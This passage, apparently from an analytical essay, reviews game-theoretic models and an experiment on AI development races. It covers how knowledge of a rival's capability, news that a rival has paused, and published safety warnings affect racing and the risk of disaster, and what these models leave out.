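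In the 2013 model, if two states with maximum enmity know they are exactly equal, they abandon all precautions and disaster is certain. With some luck involved, each state has less reason to sacrifice safety for a tiny lead, because it might lose anyway. Lowering its safety by a tiny amount *t* raises its chance of winning by only *m* × *t*/4. By the same reasoning as before, its best safety level is 2/*m*, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is therefore zero if *m* is 2 or less, 50 per cent if *m* is 4, and 90 per cent if *m* is 20.

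When states know only their own strength, luck makes less difference. The danger comes mostly from weak states that fear they are behind, and these states respond more slowly to a change in *m*. Open knowledge is therefore safer in a less decisive race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with capabilities from 0 to 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, open knowledge becomes riskier when *m* passes about 6. Even then it may not add much danger, since the 2013 formulas for a perfectly decisive race, with the same numbers, put the risk at about 49 per cent under both conditions.

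The analysis also allows for the loser causing a disaster, since a state that is behind may still run dangerous tests. This raises the risk whatever the states know, because each benefits less from its own precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which research will succeed, but does harm near the end. They support this with the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American scientists were rushing their work and keeping it secret. This fits the theory, but a world war had also begun, which would have made the rivals more secretive and hostile anyway.

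Their account of the missile gap is less convincing. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But the United States built most of its Minuteman missiles after learning from satellites roughly how few the Soviet Union had. The model also treats racing only as neglecting safety tests, whereas the United States raced by building a thousand missiles.

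It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who expect rapid progress probably also think a race is decisive. They regarded talk of imminent human-level AI as hype, citing a survey that gave AI a 50 per cent chance of surpassing people at every job by about 2060. Progress since has been much faster than the survey implied, which by their reasoning makes openness look more dangerous. But Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, so a small lead has not yet proved decisive. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to dominate the world will think the race far more decisive than someone who expects AI to spread like electricity.

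In an online summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading AI companies published research on capabilities and still invested a lot in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's predictions. This is weak evidence against that model, because the companies may have had little enmity towards each other. They also sensibly warned against relying too much on any single model, including the one they describe.

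### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

A company that would pause if its rivals did needs to know what they are doing more than how strong they are. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this kind of knowledge in a model of two firms whose research becomes more dangerous as it advances. Each firm can stop for good and keep earning money from what it has built, and the danger ends once both have stopped.

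If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms are slow to see that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind, and racing until disaster can become an equilibrium.

Faster news doesn't always help, however. In an example in Fudenberg and Koh's July draft, each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 times as long as the average wait for disaster, checking on the rival is nearly pointless, and both firms may stop immediately. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 times as long, each firm prefers to wait and check, so neither stops. Below 0.56, some cooperation returns, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon.

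In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down, speed up again, and hide their newest models for a while, as AI companies do. Suppose safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development, and two firms have agreed to go no faster than safety research. A firm that secretly develops AI at top speed for six months gains a lead equal to three months of work at that speed. The longer a firm can hide its cheating, the more tempting cheating becomes. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour placing outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, inside the companies. But if the risk of disaster is low enough, the firms race even when they can see all of each other's work.

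They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But governments would have to get the same information from spies, satellites or an inspection treaty, which are all slower and less reliable than an on-site evaluator.

### Warnings that reveal progress

A company can also reveal its progress without meaning to. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but competitors also learned from it that such a model was possible. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a danger it has discovered, and a rival that then decides whether to speed up.

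Advanced laboratories lose most if the rival speeds up, so they publish warnings less often than other laboratories do. The rival knows this and does not treat every warning as a sign of a breakthrough. If it always sped up after a warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that a warning would no longer justify speeding up. In equilibrium, the rival therefore speeds up after only some warnings.

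Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and that the rival will speed up only if it sees at least an even chance that a warning came from one of them. Under one set of payoffs, laboratories publish 6 per cent of their findings and the rival responds to a quarter of the warnings by speeding up. If a government doubles the reward for publishing, laboratories publish 12 per cent and the rival speeds up in response to half of the warnings. The rival now speeds up four times as often, yet it still sees an even chance that each warning came from an advanced laboratory. An analyst who read only the warnings would see more of them but nothing else unusual.

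Ding finds that a laboratory's voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even though they sometimes speed up a rival, if the laboratory's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Large subsidies can undo this by paying laboratories to publish warnings that do more harm than good. If a laboratory's lead is too big for a rival to close, news of its progress discourages the rival.

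### People in a simulated race

All these models assume that competitors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple race in pairs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

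Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. In one version of that analysis, their odds of choosing it were about 80 per cent higher.

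The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analyses, the effect of being ahead or behind was statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The researchers also did not vary what players knew about each other, so the experiment can't show that hiding an opponent's moves would have made players more careful. It does suggest that people respond to what a rival has just done, whereas the 2013 model includes only the rival's strength.

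### Knowing the rival or knowing the range

These models were not designed to compare ways of gathering intelligence, so applying them to that choice requires interpretation. Capability-specific intelligence resembles learning a rival's exact strength, while trajectory-based intelligence resembles learning the range that strength probably falls in, and perhaps how decisive the race will be. On that reading, the 2013 model seems to support trajectory work, because when enmity is at its maximum, two governments that know only the range of each other's strength are on average at least as safe as two that know the exact level.

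This argument has a serious flaw, because the teams in the model always know the correct range. The table therefore shows the effect of adding specific knowledge to a perfect forecast, but real forecasts have been badly wrong. American analysts in 1956 would have done much better with an accurate count of Soviet bombers than with their estimate of how many there would be by 1959.

A forecast can also cause racing by itself. Suppose that two teams with maximum enmity know only their own capabilities and believe that a rival's could be as low as 0. A team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5. Both teams then read a forecast that nobody in the race is now below 0.5. The same team now chooses 0.25, so if it wins, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent instead of 50, although it has learned nothing specific about its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a state may cut corners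 just because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive, even if it disagrees.

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the most useful thing to know is whether a rival is still in the race. An agency might learn this from a single spy report or from years of watching budgets, chips and staff, so it isn't clearly a matter of either watching particular capabilities or judging the overall direction.

### What the models leave out

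In the 2013 model, when both teams know both capabilities, each also knows that the other knows. Spying normally informs only one side about its rival's capability, while the other side acts as if nobody were watching. Neither the 2013 model nor the 2023 one covers this case, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list spying and voluntary disclosure as subjects for later research.

States in these models also never fake their capabilities. In reality, a state in the lead would like to look too far ahead to catch, so that its rival gives up, though Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles had the opposite effect. If an intelligence service reports a faked capability as fact, two states that are actually far apart may race as if they were close.

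In the 2013 model, a team can respond to a rival only by changing its own precautions. It can't buy a decoy, jam a radio or hide, yet such countermeasures are the main use of capability-specific intelligence. For example, a minister who learns that Heron works poorly underneath freighters sends her submarines there. This makes her country safer without speeding anything up, but the model doesn't include that benefit. It also leaves out preventive war, since a team can't attack its rival's laboratory.

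These models also assume fixed budgets. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that technology races are usually too short for a state to increase its military spending by much, but the Manhattan Project, one of their own examples, grew from almost nothing to 0.4 per cent of American GDP by 1944. The models can therefore suggest when knowing a rival's strength leads a government to cut corners, but not when it leads a government to buy more weapons, which is what "arms race" usually means and is central to the security dilemma.

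Other researchers have added agreements to these models. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the weaker side gives up one technology and the stronger side shares other discoveries in return. Keeping the pact is sometimes in both sides' interest. Knowing each other's strength may help, because the two sides have to agree on which of them is behind and how much its restraint is worth.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses why arms control treaties are rare, and notes that inspections thorough enough to prove a state's compliance may also expose its military secrets. A state may then prefer an arms race to being inspected. This problem could be acute for AI. To confirm that China had stopped training a model, an inspector would need to see computers that might also be running software for its armed forces.
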